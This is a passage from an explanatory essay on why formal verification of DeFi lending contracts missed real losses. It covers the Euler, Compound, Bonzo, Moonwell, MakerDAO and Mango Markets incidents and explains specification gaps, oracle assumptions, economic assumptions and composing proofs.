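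Balancer v3 has explicit rounding directions for all its calculations, and both Certora and Trail of Bits confirmed that it does not have the flaw. But parts of v3 were too complex for the prover, so Certora used additional tests there. Certora says the round-trip rule for simplified pools makes such exploits highly unlikely but does not exclude all of them. This claim is weaker than a proof about the contract itself, though it is more relevant to the 2025 loss than anything Certora had proved about v2.

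### Euler's later function

Euler, a lending service, changed its code after Certora had formally verified it. DeFiSafety (2023), a review of Euler's documentation and audits, dates the verification to 31 October 2021, six weeks before the service launched. Certora found three high-severity faults, all of which Euler fixed, and six lesser ones. DeFiSafety does not list the properties Certora proved.

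The function that failed did not exist at the time. In 2022 an outside researcher reported a smaller fault that let someone take the first deposit in a new market by acting just before the depositor. One of Euler's founders writes that all the previous auditors had missed it. Euler's documentation page *Audits* lists Certora among those auditors, so the 2021 rules evidently had a gap here too.

As part of the repair, Euler's developers added a function that let users donate some of their deposits to the service's reserves. A donation reduced the user's collateral, but the function didn't check that the remaining collateral still covered the user's debt. The company that audited the repair had also insured Euler for $10 million, so it had good reason to be careful, but it missed the omission. The function was live by July 2022. On 13 March 2023 an attacker used it to take about $197 million.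 The attacker later returned assets worth about $240 million, because the price of ether had risen.

Veridise, a firm that sells verification, observes that every valuation in the Euler attack was correct, so better price data would not have helped. According to CryptoPotato's report on a post-mortem by Omniscia, another of Euler's auditors, the function stayed in place for eight months despite a $1 million reward for reporting a serious bug.

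A proof by induction must cover every operation of a contract, so it becomes incomplete when developers add a new one. Running the prover again would have covered the new function if the specification contained a rule about account health.

Euler did have such a rule in prose. The developer anajuliabit, in *euler hack poc*, quotes it from Euler's list of invariants: after adjusting for risk, no action should leave an account with debts greater than its assets. The people at Euler therefore knew the property they needed, but their automated tests did not include it, and the new function violated it.

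For the next version of the service, Certora proved a property about account health that both companies call the "Holy Grail". Certora's *The Holy Grail* argues that a specification can be simpler to understand than the exploits it prevents. This seems right, since account health takes one sentence to describe and the attack takes several paragraphs, but it's easy to get even that one sentence wrong.

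In Euler's wording, a user's health should not change unless their balances or the prices of their assets change. Taken literally, this would have permitted the 2023 donation, because a donation changes the user's balance. Certora's slides for the FMCAD conference on formal methods quote a press report that says accounts "stay healthy under all conditions" and credits the proof with a safeguard that would have prevented the 2023 attack. "Under all conditions" is too strong for any lending service, because a fall in the price of the collateral can make a loan unhealthy even if nobody does anything wrong.

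A rule that excludes the attack and allows for falling prices would be

healthy before an action, and same prices before and after → healthy after the action.

The rule also needs the words "healthy before". Without them, it would forbid a borrower whose account is already unhealthy from repaying part of the debt unless the repayment made the account healthy again. Certora's formal rule is presumably more careful than the English summaries of it, but most depositors will read only the summaries.

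### Writing down what people want

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that repeats. A team could write a program for each reading and prove each correct against its own specification, but the proofs would not show which program the user wanted.

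Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. He argues that checking the specification is the main bottleneck, because only the user can judge whether it is right. AI has made the problem more pressing, since it produces code faster than people can review it.

Part of the checking can nevertheless be automated. A good specification should accept correct results and reject wrong ones. To measure the second ability, Lahiri takes examples with known correct outputs, alters the outputs, and counts how many of the altered versions the specification rejects. Expert reviewers had given a "strong" rating to one specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. An empty result always satisfies both conditions. The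 automated check showed that the specification failed to require every common element to appear in the result. Across the full set, the method also found three specifications that the reviewers had mislabelled and two that contained copying errors.

Anyone could have applied the same method to the Balancer rules in 2022, without suspecting a rounding error, by altering the outcome of a swap and checking whether it violated the specification. For example, a swap that pays $9 for $10 worth of tokens satisfies both the supply rule and the minting rule.

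It would not have settled the matter, though, because an altered outcome that passes the rules reveals a gap in the specification whether or not the code ever produces that outcome. Most specifications leave much out on purpose, so checking a large contract would turn up many such gaps, and somebody would have to decide which to close. Lahiri lists as an open problem how to rank specifications by the bugs they would prevent.

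Another approach is to ask the user about ambiguous cases. TiCoder, a tool Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that make them produce different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 40% of AI-written code without the tool and 84% with it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the effect is large.

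A tool like this might even have flagged Balancer's rounding, because versions of the code that round up and round down can give results that differ by one unit. But the user also has to know why the difference matters. Balancer's developers had considered the question and concluded, in their comment, that the effect would be minimal.

Lahiri also counts formalising changes to existing code among the unsolved problems. Most programming consists of such changes, Lahiri notes, and what the user wants then includes whatever the old code already did right. Euler's developers, for example, set out to protect first depositors. They also wanted every borrower's collateral to keep covering the debt, but this was so obvious that it was easy to leave out of the request.

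The specification for an AI agent, which acts through software on a user's instructions, may depend on what the user meant by each request. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) suggests logical specifications in which some of the terms are in ordinary language or rely partly on neural networks. This resembles Level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking of specifications. A verifier might then prove that an agent deletes only files that a neural network classifies as unwanted. The user would still have to find out whether the network's classifications match their own.

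## Oracle assumptions: when reported prices are wrong

Even a well-written rule about account health depends on the prices the oracle reports, which a proof about the contract must take as external inputs.

### How a proof handles the price

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, looks up the price of every token in a user's account before it grants a loan. It multiplies the value of the collateral by a "collateral factor" below 1, such as 0.7, then subtracts the user's debts, including the new loan. If the result isn't positive, it rejects the loan. Deng, Beillahi and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding DeFi Smart Contracts against Oracle Deviations*, model each reported price in this calculation as a free variable, a number that the contract's code does not determine.

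A team that wants to prove something about a contract that relies on reported prices usually either assumes that the prices are correct or writes that assumption into the code. OpenZeppelin (2020) assumed an honest and working price oracle when it audited Compound's market for dai, a token designed to stay at one US dollar. This assumption allows strong conclusions, such as that every new loan is worth less than its collateral, but they no longer apply once the price is wrong. In April 2020, OpenZeppelin reviewed a change that wrote the assumption into the code by fixing the prices of USDC and USDT, two other dollar tokens, at $1. Nobody could then tamper with those prices, but the contract would still value either token at $1 if it fell to 90 cents.

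Alternatively, the team can let the reported price be any number. As in the earlier example of the 75% limit, the theorem then holds however wrong the oracle is, but it doesn't guarantee that the collateral covers the loan.

A reported price can become wrong at three points before it reaches the contract. The source may report real trades at a price that differs from the wider market's. The feed, which checks prices and puts them on the blockchain, may accept a false one. Or developers may connect a correct feed to the contract incorrectly. All three differ from the Mango Markets case, where a trader moved the market itself.

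### Compound: a price from one exchange

On 26 November 2020, dai briefly rose by about 30% on Coinbase Pro, the exchange from which Compound took its prices. According to BeInCrypto, it stayed at its peak of $1.34 for four minutes. People who had borrowed dai appeared to owe 30% more, which triggered liquidations. The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* (2020) counted $88.4 million of liquidated collateral from blockchain records, and Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that 124 users were affected. The tracking service LoanScan showed $103 million, a figure The Block calls inaccurate. Compound's previous one-day record was about $6.3 million.

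The losses fell on borrowers. Suppose someone owes 1,000 dai against $1,600 of ether, with a collateral factor of 0.75. The borrowing limit is $1,200, so the loan is safe while dai costs $1. At a reported price of $1.30, the debt counts as $1,300, and anyone may liquidate it. A liquidator who repays 500 dai gets credit for $650 and, with the 8% bonus that Compound paid in April of that year, takes $702 of ether. At the normal price of dai, the borrower has given up $702 to clear $500 of debt, while the depositors lose nothing.

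As a safeguard, Compound checked the Coinbase price against a recent average from Uniswap, an automated exchange, and allowed a difference of up to 20%, according to a Bitpush report citing Leshner. If the average had stayed at $1, the check would have rejected a price of $1.30. But dai had also risen on Uniswap, while it remained fairly stable on two other exchanges, Kraken and Bitfinex. BeInCrypto reported that the spike occurred only on Coinbase, which is hard to reconcile with a working check. Conference slides published by the BIS, an organisation of central banks, also list both Coinbase and Uniswap. The slides do not establish whether anyone manipulated the price.

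The false assumption was therefore that Coinbase and Uniswap prices reflected the market whenever they roughly agreed. A second source is a useful check on the first only if the same event is unlikely to distort both.

Compound's *Security* page states that Certora formally verified the protocol and that its tool was part of Compound's continuous integration, the automatic checks that run when developers change code. The page doesn't name the properties Certora proved or the version of the code. Certora's *Formal Verification of Aave's protocol-V2* (2020), a report on a similar service completed a month before the Compound liquidations, gives some idea of the usual scope. The main contracts it lists are the lending pool and the tokens that record deposits and debts, with no price oracle among them. OpenZeppelin's audit of Compound's oracle contracts likewise excluded the connection between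 the oracle and Compound, as well as all systems outside the blockchain.

Accounts of the incident don't suggest that Compound's contracts violated any property Certora had proved. As designed, the contracts let users liquidate loans that exceeded the limit at the reported price. Leshner said that some users thought the protocol had performed flawlessly, while others blamed its reliance on one exchange. Both groups had a point, since the code followed its rule but no proof about it could have established what dai cost on Kraken.

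### Bonzo Lend: a feed that accepted a false price

Bonzo Lend, a lending service on the Hedera blockchain, lost about $9.05 million on 10 July 2026. The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026) summarises Bonzo's preliminary incident report. Bonzo took prices from Supra, an outside oracle provider. Supra's verifier, a smart contract, should have accepted a new price only if Supra's authorised signers had validly signed it cryptographically. Because of a flaw in the signature check, the verifier accepted a price that none of them had approved.

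The reported price of SAUCE, a token worth between one and two cents, was too high by a factor of about a trillion. A deposit worth a few dollars therefore counted as trillions, and the attacker borrowed $9 million against it. A rule like the 75% limit would have held throughout, because the loan was a tiny fraction of the collateral's reported value.

A correct price arrived 45 minutes later, and Bonzo paused lending five minutes after that. Another user had borrowed about $1 million in the meantime but promised to return it, so Bonzo left that sum out of its total. The Bonzo Finance Foundation later pledged to fund a full recovery, with backing from the Hedera Foundation, according to the security firm QuillAudits.

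Neither The Block nor QuillAudits mentions a formal proof of Bonzo's contracts or Supra's verifier, so the loss doesn't count as the failure of one. QuillAudits relays Hedera's statement that Bonzo's own contracts worked exactly as designed. The incident does, however, point to a property that somebody could usefully have proved:

verifier accepts a price → an authorised signer signed that price.

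This property depends only on the verifier's code and the standard assumption that nobody can forge a signature. Formal verification could therefore have caught the fault at Bonzo, but the problem at Compound was in the markets.

The property establishes who sent a price, but an authentic price may still be absurd. In November 2025, a feed from Chainlink, the lending service Moonwell's oracle provider, priced one ether-backed token at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that an attacker began borrowing against the token within 30 seconds. A limit on how far a price may move in one update would have blocked both this price and the one at Bonzo. Only a fairly tight limit would have blocked the $1.30 price for dai, and a tight limit also blocks genuine prices in a crash.

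### Moonwell: a missing multiplication

Moonwell suffered another loss three months later, this time with a feed that reported the right number. cbETH is a token that represents ether its owner has staked, meaning locked up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. As the rewards accumulate, each cbETH becomes worth more ether. Its price in dollars therefore comes from two numbers:

dollars per cbETH = ether per cbETH × dollars per ether.

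In February 2026, cbETH was worth roughly 1.12 × $1,960, or about $2,200. On 15 February, Moonwell switched to a new configuration that left out the second number, so its contracts valued cbETH at $1.12. The Defiant, citing Moonwell's incident summary, reports that liquidators seized 1,096 cbETH and that Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of bad debt, loans that nobody is likely to repay. Moonwell's recovery proposal, in a version reposted by the crypto exchange MEXC, puts the net losses of 181 borrowers at about $2.68 million. That figure is the collateral they lost minus the debt liquidators repaid for them, so it measures a different harm from the bad debt.

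Moonwell's contributors noticed the error within four minutes and cut the limit on new cbETH borrowing almost to zero. But correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period totaling five days, and liquidations continued in the meantime, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account of the incident. A waiting period protects users from hasty or malicious changes, but here it also delayed the repair, so a runtime monitor that only raised an alarm would not have been enough.

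The incident attracted attention because the developers had written part of the change with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the model as a co-author of the faulty code. Claude did co-author the change as a whole, but that doesn't establish who made the mistake. Rekt blames the AI, yet the contributions it lists for Claude are small repairs and checks and do not include the choice of price source. The human reviewers, the voters, Claude and a second AI tool that reviewed the code all missed the error. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the auditor who first blamed Claude later said that senior developers could have made the same mistake and faulted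 Moonwell's testing instead.

One test Claude added checks that the price is greater than zero. A price of $1.12 passes, so the test was too weak. Requiring the new configuration to give nearly the same price as the old one at the switch would have exposed the error immediately.

None of these accounts mentions a formal proof of the configuration. A proof of the lending code alone would probably not have helped, because the mistake was in how developers supplied the price. But without any knowledge of the market, the developers could have attached units to the numbers and had a tool reject "ether per cbETH" wherever the contract requires "dollars per cbETH".

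Mismatches of this kind are easy to overlook when different people check the two sides. OpenZeppelin found a milder one at Compound in July 2020. Compound's specification required a price feed to return zero if it had no price for a token, but the new feed cancelled the whole transaction instead. The developers' tests did not cover this case. The auditors saw no security risk to the feed, but they warned of unexpected errors in other code that used it.

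### Allowing for a limited error

An analysis can assume that the reported price is within some percentage of the true one, which is a middle course between assuming the price is correct and allowing any price. Deng and colleagues built a tool called OVer that takes this approach. It reads a contract's source code and extracts the checks that depend on prices. It then makes two versions of each check, one with the reported prices and one with the true prices, and uses a solver to determine whether a transaction could pass the first and fail the second.

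For a loan with one kind of collateral, the result can be worked out by hand. Let *f* be the collateral factor and *δ* the largest possible error, as a share of the true price. In the worst case, the oracle overstates the collateral by *δ* and understates the debt by *δ*. A loan that only just passes the contract's check then has

true debt / true collateral = *f* × (1 + *δ*) / (1 − *δ*).

With *f* = 0.7 and an error of 10%, the ratio is about 0.86. A safety margin of 30% has shrunk to 14%, which matches OVer's result for Compound. The collateral still covers the debt as long as the ratio is at most 1, or

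*δ* ≤ (1 − *f*) / (1 + *f*).

For *f* = 0.7 the limit is between 17% and 18%. Deng and colleagues applied OVer to nine real services and a fictional one, TestAMM, and it analysed the code of each in less than nine seconds. They then calculated how large an error each could tolerate with its chosen settings:

| Service | Source of prices | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|
| TestAMM (fictional) | Automated exchange | 42% |
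| Warp | Uniswap | 20% |
| Compound | Its own feed, checked against Uniswap | 17% |
| Euler | Uniswap | 9% |
| Morpho | Chainlink | 9% |
| Aave | Chainlink | 8% |
| dForce | Chainlink | 8% |
| xToken | Several | 2% |
| Solo | Chainlink | 0% |
| Beefy | Varies | 0% |

xToken and Beefy do not require extra collateral, so their only margin is the fee they charge, which is at most 2% at xToken and nothing at Beefy.

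To see whether such errors occur, Deng and colleagues examined ether prices on the most volatile days between June 2020 and September 2022. The price on Chainlink changed by up to 13.9% within about half an hour, and the price on Uniswap by up to 42.5% between consecutive updates. They concluded that the safety margins of six of seven services had been too small at least some of the time.

This may overstate the danger for some services. If the true price lay between two successive reported prices, the earlier one was wrong by at most the change between them. The 8% limits for Aave and dForce also match the formula above, which assumes that two prices are wrong in opposite directions. If a borrower holds ether and owes dollars, or the reverse, and only the ether price is wrong, a factor of 0.85 tolerates an error of at least 15%, which is more than the largest change on Chainlink. For Euler,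 the change on Uniswap exceeds the limit under either calculation.

The finding about delays is more robust. Some services wait before using a new price so that a false one does not take effect at once. MakerDAO, the service behind dai, waits an hour. In simulations by Deng and colleagues, this delay reduced one error from 12.6% to 7.8% but raised the largest error in another period from 3.3% to 15.3%. A delay gives people time to catch a false price, but it also makes correct prices out of date when the market is moving fast.

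OVer's guarantee depends on *δ*, which OVer cannot supply. A user has to either state how wrong the oracle might be or accept the calculated limit and make sure the error stays below it. The errors in all three incidents would have exceeded Compound's limit of 17%. The dai price was about 30% too high, the SAUCE price was a trillion times too high, and the cbETH price was 99.9% too low. The limit also protects depositors rather than borrowers. Someone who has borrowed right up to the threshold can lose collateral after even a tiny error in the wrong direction.

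Deng and colleagues suggest having the contract reject prices whose error exceeds the limit. But the contract has no access to the true price, so it has to compare the reported price with a substitute, such as another exchange's price or an earlier price. Compound compared reported prices with Uniswap's, and this check failed when the Uniswap price rose too. A substitute can also be wrong while the market price is right. At Aave, a misconfigured cap on the price of a staked-ether token held the reported price below the market rate and set off $26 million of liquidations, according to Value The Markets' *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*.

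## Economic assumptions: when people do not behave as the design expects

A lending service can receive correct prices and still lose money if nobody buys the collateral. Most such services rely on an economic assumption, a claim about incentives, liquidity or participation that the code depends on but cannot enforce. For example, a contract can offer liquidators a discount, but it can't make them turn up or ensure that they have the money to pay. The assumption becomes part of the world model if a team writes it into its theorem, but often nobody writes it down.

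### How MakerDAO sold collateral

MakerDAO issues dai, a token meant to stay at one dollar, as loans to people who lock up collateral in a "vault". If the collateral's value falls too low relative to the debt, the service auctions it for dai and uses the proceeds to cancel the debt. The bidders, called keepers, are mostly outsiders who run bots and hope to buy the collateral cheaply.

MakerDAO's *Flipper* documents the auction contract in use in 2020, which had two phases. Keepers first offered rising amounts of dai for the whole lot, and by default each bid had to beat the last by 5%. Once a bid covered the debt, keepers competed by accepting less and less collateral for the same amount of dai, and the remaining collateral went back to the vault's owner. A bid won if nobody beat it within a set time.

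Suppose a vault holds $150 of ether against a debt of 100 dai. Penalties aside, a keeper in a competitive auction pays 100 dai for slightly more than $100 of ether, and the owner gets back almost $50. But if the only bid is a fraction of a cent, the keeper who made it gets all $150 of ether. MakerDAO is then short 100 dai, and the owner, who still has the borrowed dai, is $50 worse off.

### What the proofs covered

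When MakerDAO released the code for this version of dai in 2018, its chief technology officer, Andy Milenius, called it the first major blockchain application to be formally verified. The proofs then covered only the core accounting contract. By July 2019, according to MakerDAO's *MCD Bug Bounty Announcement and Security Roadmap Update* (2019), the team had "largely completed" proofs of the core system, the dai token and the auction contracts. The *MCD Security Roadmap Update* (2019), published in October, confirms the proofs of the core contracts but does not mention the auction contracts separately. The system launched on 18 November.

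The proofs are public in DappHub's *k-dss*. For each function, Lev Livnev, Denis Erfurt and Martin Lundfall specified when it succeeds and how it changes the stored numbers. A prover then checked the contract's bytecode against these specifications. For example, one function cancels an amount of dai against the same amount of bad debt. Its specification requires it to subtract that amount from four stored totals if the caller has permission and all the results are in range, and to fail otherwise.

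For an auction, similar claims would be that the contract accepts any bid that beats the last one by the required margin, and that the highest bidder gets the collateral when the auction ends. Both claims are true whether the winning bid is 100 dai or a fraction of a cent.

A rule about the whole system would not necessarily have helped either. Barry and Kirstein (2022), in *When Invariants Aren't*, discuss what MakerDAO's engineers called the Fundamental Equation of DAI:

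dai in existence = debt owed by vaults + unbacked debt.

MakerDAO's engineers had long believed that the total amount of dai always equals the dai that vaults owe plus the dai that is unbacked. Certora's prover found an exception, but only MakerDAO's governance or trusted contracts could trigger it. The equation can hold even when some dai has no backing. Suppose there are 1,000 dai and vaults owe all of it. When MakerDAO liquidates a vault that owes 100, the sum changes from 1,000 + 0 to 900 + 100. If the auction of the vault's collateral raises nothing, the 100 dai stay unbacked and the equation still holds.

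MakerDAO warned in a July 2019 post that the proofs could not catch logical errors or cover more than a single transaction, whereas an auction consists of many transactions by different people. The company Runtime Verification was building a more abstract model of the system, and outside auditors had covered both the auctions and what MakerDAO called "incentive reasoning".

### March 2020

On 12 and 13 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread and an oil price war began, ether lost more than half its value within 36 hours. According to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), people sent so many transactions that Ethereum became congested. Fees rose sharply, and many transactions arrived late or failed. About 1,200 vaults fell below their required collateral, which led to 4,447 auctions.

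Only about four keepers were active. The one run by the Maker Foundation, which supported the project's development, had technical problems and could not bid properly for several hours. Another ran out of dai and stopped bidding until it found more. The other two began bidding just above zero. Dai was scarce, at one point trading at almost $1.13, and keepers who had won ether couldn't convert it back into dai fast enough to bid again. They also had little time to outbid each other. CoinDesk's *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses* reports that a bid won after ten minutes without a competing offer. The default in MakerDAO's documentation is three hours.

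Loss figures vary partly because they measure different things. CoinDesk cites a count by the research team Whiterabbit, in which 1,462 of 3,994 liquidations gave away a total of $8.3 million in collateral almost free. MakerDAO put its own shortfall at about 5.4 million dai. Vault owners got back up to $2.5 million less collateral than they might have in working auctions, according to an estimate in The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020). These numbers are roughly consistent, since the shortfall and the owners' loss add up to about 7.9 million, close to Whiterabbit's 8.3 million. The keeper's $150 in the example above is likewise the sum of a $100 shortfall and a $50 loss to the owner.

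MakerDAO covered its shortfall by creating 20,980 new MKR, its governance voting token, and selling them for 5.3 million dai. Existing MKR holders therefore paid through dilution. The vault owners received no compensation. MakerDAO wrote that there was too little evidence to tell whether the low bids were a planned attack.

The design assumed that several keepers would have enough dai and be able to place competing bids in time, and that assumption failed. None of these accounts attributes the loss to a contract that violated its specification. *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021) found that the liquidation mechanism worked well most of the time but had difficulties under stress. This is a serious weakness because the mechanism matters most during a crash. The fall in ether's price triggered the auctions and also helped to clog the network and use up the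 keepers' dai.

If the model had let keepers do anything, including nothing, a prover could have found a case in which nobody makes a serious bid and the ether sells for almost nothing. But it would have found such a case for every auction design, because no auction raises money without bidders. To prove anything useful about solvency, the team would have had to assume something like "at least two keepers with enough dai can each place a bid within ten minutes". That assumption might still have been false in March, but people could have checked it against the number of keepers and the state of the network.

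### A design that needs less from its bidders

Governance first changed the auction settings to suit the network's real capacity and accepted as collateral USDC, a dollar token whose value would not fall along with ether. Later MakerDAO replaced the auctions themselves. ChainSecurity's *MakerDAO Liquidations 2.0 Security Audit* describes the main change as a move to Dutch auctions, in which the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. The sale is complete at that point, so keepers no longer need dai of their own. They can take out a flash loan, buy the collateral, sell it elsewhere and repay the loan in one transaction. A new payment scheme also rewards them for starting liquidations.

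This is an improvement because far more people can take part. But the new auctions still need working exchanges where the collateral can be sold and a network that processes purchases before the price has fallen too far. A keeper who expects no competition can also wait for a lower price. The redesign made the economic assumption weaker and more plausible but could not remove it.

### Mango Markets: a correct price in a thin market

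In October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending service. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that he traded with himself to raise the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, and then borrowed other users' assets against contracts tied to that price. Eisenberg called this a successful and legal trading strategy. The oracle reported the price at which MNGO was actually trading, so it did not fail in the way that Bonzo's or Moonwell's did, and it is hard to say exactly what did fail. Published accounts do not mention any formal verification of Mango's code, so the loss is not evidence against a proof.

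A token's price can be correct and still far exceed what each token would bring in a large sale. Suppose the token's only market is an automated exchange that holds 10,000 tokens and $10,000 and keeps the product of the two constant. The price is $1. Selling 90,000 tokens there would leave the exchange with 100,000 tokens and $1,000, so the seller would receive $9,000, or ten cents per token. A service that lends 75% of the reported value of those 90,000 tokens would lend $67,500 against collateral that would sell for $9,000. This can happen without manipulation or oracle error, because the sale price *s* in the earlier lending example depends on how many tokens are for sale.

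In a market this thin, one person may also be able to raise the price. The lender then relies on the economic assumption that raising the price costs more than the extra borrowing it allows. This assumption can fail when other traders withdraw their money from the market. Code can't enforce it, but can limit total lending against the token.

Whether Mango's loss was a specification gap or a world-model error again depends on whether its developers had stated such an assumption. Eisenberg's defence implies that nothing failed, since he says he used the service as its rules allowed.

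### What the courts made of Mango's rules

In 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. The US Department of Justice described the case as its first involving open-market manipulation in cryptocurrency (*Man Convicted in $110 Million Cryptocurrency Scheme*). On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the two commodities convictions, leaving prosecutors free to consider a new trial, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025).

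The judge threw out the commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the case belonged in that court's district. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the prosecutors relied on a vendor's staff in Manhattan, who had helped to detect the trades, and on an investor in Poughkeepsie, who had tried to withdraw MNGO. The judge found that neither activity was an essential part of the alleged crimes. This part of the decision did not depend on Mango's rules.

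The judge acquitted Eisenberg at least partly because he found no false statement on which a fraud conviction could rest. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. The platform itself measured the value of the collateral, so in his view Eisenberg had not misrepresented it.

Prosecutors appealed, and in a brief of 22 December 2025 they argued that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay. They also cited the instructions in Mango's user guide for borrowers to pay interest and keep their "Health Ratio" above zero until they had repaid the loan. The appeals court does not appear to have published a ruling by early December 2026.

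The two sides are in effect arguing over whether the user guide is part of Mango's specification. The answer matters less to depositors than it does in court, because a fraud conviction requires a false statement, while depositors needed protection from this loss whether or not anyone lied to them. If the acquittal stands because Mango's rules did not forbid what Eisenberg did, that would support the view that the rules were incomplete.

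The insurer Nexus Mutual had to make a similar judgment in 2020, after an attack on the lending service bZx. Its policy covered faults in the code but not in the design. According to *Clockwork Finance* (Babel, Daian and colleagues, 2021), the insurer decided to pay because bZx's developers had intended a check that would have prevented the loss, and a coding error had let the attacker bypass it.

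### Putting profit into the specification

Babel and colleagues argue that the economics can itself be formalised. They measure security by how much money a participant could take out of a set of contracts, and call this extractable value. For a participant *P*, a state of the blockchain *s* and a set *B* of possible sequences of blocks, it is

EV(*P*, *B*, *s*) = the maximum, over all sequences in *B*, of (*P*'s final balance − *P*'s balance in *s*).

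If *P* has 10 ether and the possible sequences would leave *P* with 9, 10 or 12, the extractable value is 2 ether. Babel and colleagues focus mainly on the participant who assembles the next block, then called a miner. The miner can choose which waiting transactions to include and in what order, and can add new ones, but cannot alter other people's transactions because their owners have signed them.

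This definition is useful because a proved upper limit on extractable value also covers strategies that nobody has thought of. Babel and colleagues wrote formal models of MakerDAO and three automated exchanges (SushiSwap and two versions of Uniswap). When they ran 50 million past trades through the exchange models, the results matched the blockchain exactly. They then used a prover to test the claim that a miner could gain nothing by trading between Uniswap and SushiSwap at one particular moment. The prover refuted the claim and returned a formula for the profit, with a maximum of 123 ether. A real trader had made 76 ether from the same opportunity.

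Other results are estimates. Ten transactions can be put in more than 3.6 million orders, so the tool tried every order only for blocks with up to nine relevant trades and a sample of orders for blocks with more. Babel and colleagues extrapolated from random blocks that miners could have extracted about $56 million a month in 2021. They did not let miners add their own trades in this experiment, but they assumed that users would pay for a favourable place in the order.

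The method can also turn a vague worry into an exact condition that somebody can check. Babel and colleagues modelled a simple vote weighted by the money each side had staked, with a reward for anyone who had bet on the proposal passing. They found that a flash loan could decide the vote if the funds available to borrow exceeded the opponents' lead. A designer could require a larger lead, but the contract doesn't control how much money other services have to lend, so its safety still depends on an economic assumption.

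### What the calculation assumes about people

Babel and colleagues consider what one participant can do with the transactions others have already submitted, but they do not predict what those people will do next. In their example, a transaction that earns a miner 1 ether now would earn 10 if someone else acted first. To find the best strategy over time, the miner would need to know everyone else's strategy, which Babel and colleagues call unrealistic.

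Babel and colleagues also assume that the participant wants to make a profit. An attacker willing to lose money to destroy someone else's has an extractable value of zero, and they explicitly exclude such attacks. Their tool considers only the kinds of extra transaction that its user specifies. They acknowledge that this weakens its upper limits, since a miner might profit from a transaction the user did not list.

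The analysis of MakerDAO shows how much can depend on such choices. Babel and colleagues assumed the outcome of the auctions rather than modeling them step by step. Their simplified version of the contract assumes a perfectly efficient auction, in which the winner always pays what the collateral is worth. That was false in March 2020. Their full version assumes that miners shut out competing bids and take all the collateral. This allows for losses like those in March, although congestion and a shortage of dai were enough to cause them without any miner blocking bids. If MakerDAO had used the pessimistic assumption before launch, it would have learned that all the collateral at auction was at risk, but not how likely such a loss was.

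### Simulating the participants

To estimate that likelihood, a team needs some account of how people usually behave. In an agent-based simulation, programmers write rules for each kind of participant. For example, a simulated keeper might bid 95% of the market price as long as it has dai. The computer then generates many possible price movements and counts how often the system fails. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of DAI*, De Sclavis, Galano and colleagues (2024) wrote dai's rules in the logic programming language Prolog so that the same formal description could support both simulation and other kinds of analysis.

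Like a test, a simulation covers only the runs it generates. It can produce a probability, but that probability depends heavily on assumptions about people. Suppose each of four keepers is out of action on 5% of days. If their failures are independent, all four are out on the same day with probability 0.05⁴, or once in 160,000 days. Suppose instead that markets crash on 1% of days and that each keeper then has an 80% chance of being out of action. Each can still be out on 5% of days overall, but all four are now out together on about one day in 240. On crash days, when most auctions take place, the probability that all four are out is 41%.

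It is hard to tell these two models apart using data from quiet months, and MakerDAO's new auctions had been running for less than four months when the crash came. A team can limit the damage from a wrong guess by proving that the service stays solvent whenever keepers bid at least a stated amount, and using simulation only to estimate how often they will. If the simulated keepers are too reliable, the estimate is wrong, but the team still knows from the theorem how much bidding is enough.

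## Composability: verified parts in an unverified whole

A theorem that a lender stays solvent whenever keepers bid enough is useful only to someone who believes they will, and nobody can prove that people will bid enough. But when the condition concerns another contract, a team can try to prove it from that contract's code and then combine the two proofs.

### Joining two proofs

The usual method is assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers prove that each part keeps a guarantee as long as its surroundings satisfy an assumption, then check that the parts satisfy one another's assumptions. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) credit the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. They consider it very unlikely that a part will meet its specification with no assumptions.

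Suppose a vault contract holds people's tokens and a ledger contract decides who may withdraw them. Their developers prove three statements:

- Every deposit that the vault reports to the ledger has arrived in full.
- If every reported deposit has arrived in full, the withdrawals that the ledger approves never exceed the tokens received.
- If approved withdrawals never exceed the tokens received, the vault can pay all of them.

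Together these proofs show that the vault can always pay, as long as their assumptions hold. Suppose the token's contract takes a 1% fee on each transfer. When a user deposits 100 tokens, the vault reports 100 but receives only 99. The proof about the vault's reports must have assumed that transfers arrive in full, which isn't true of this token. The ledger's code is still correct, but the vault won't have enough tokens to pay the last person to withdraw in full.

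*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020) gives the rule for two parts connected in series. The combined guarantee covers an input only if the second part can accept every output that the first part's guarantee allows for that input, however unlikely.

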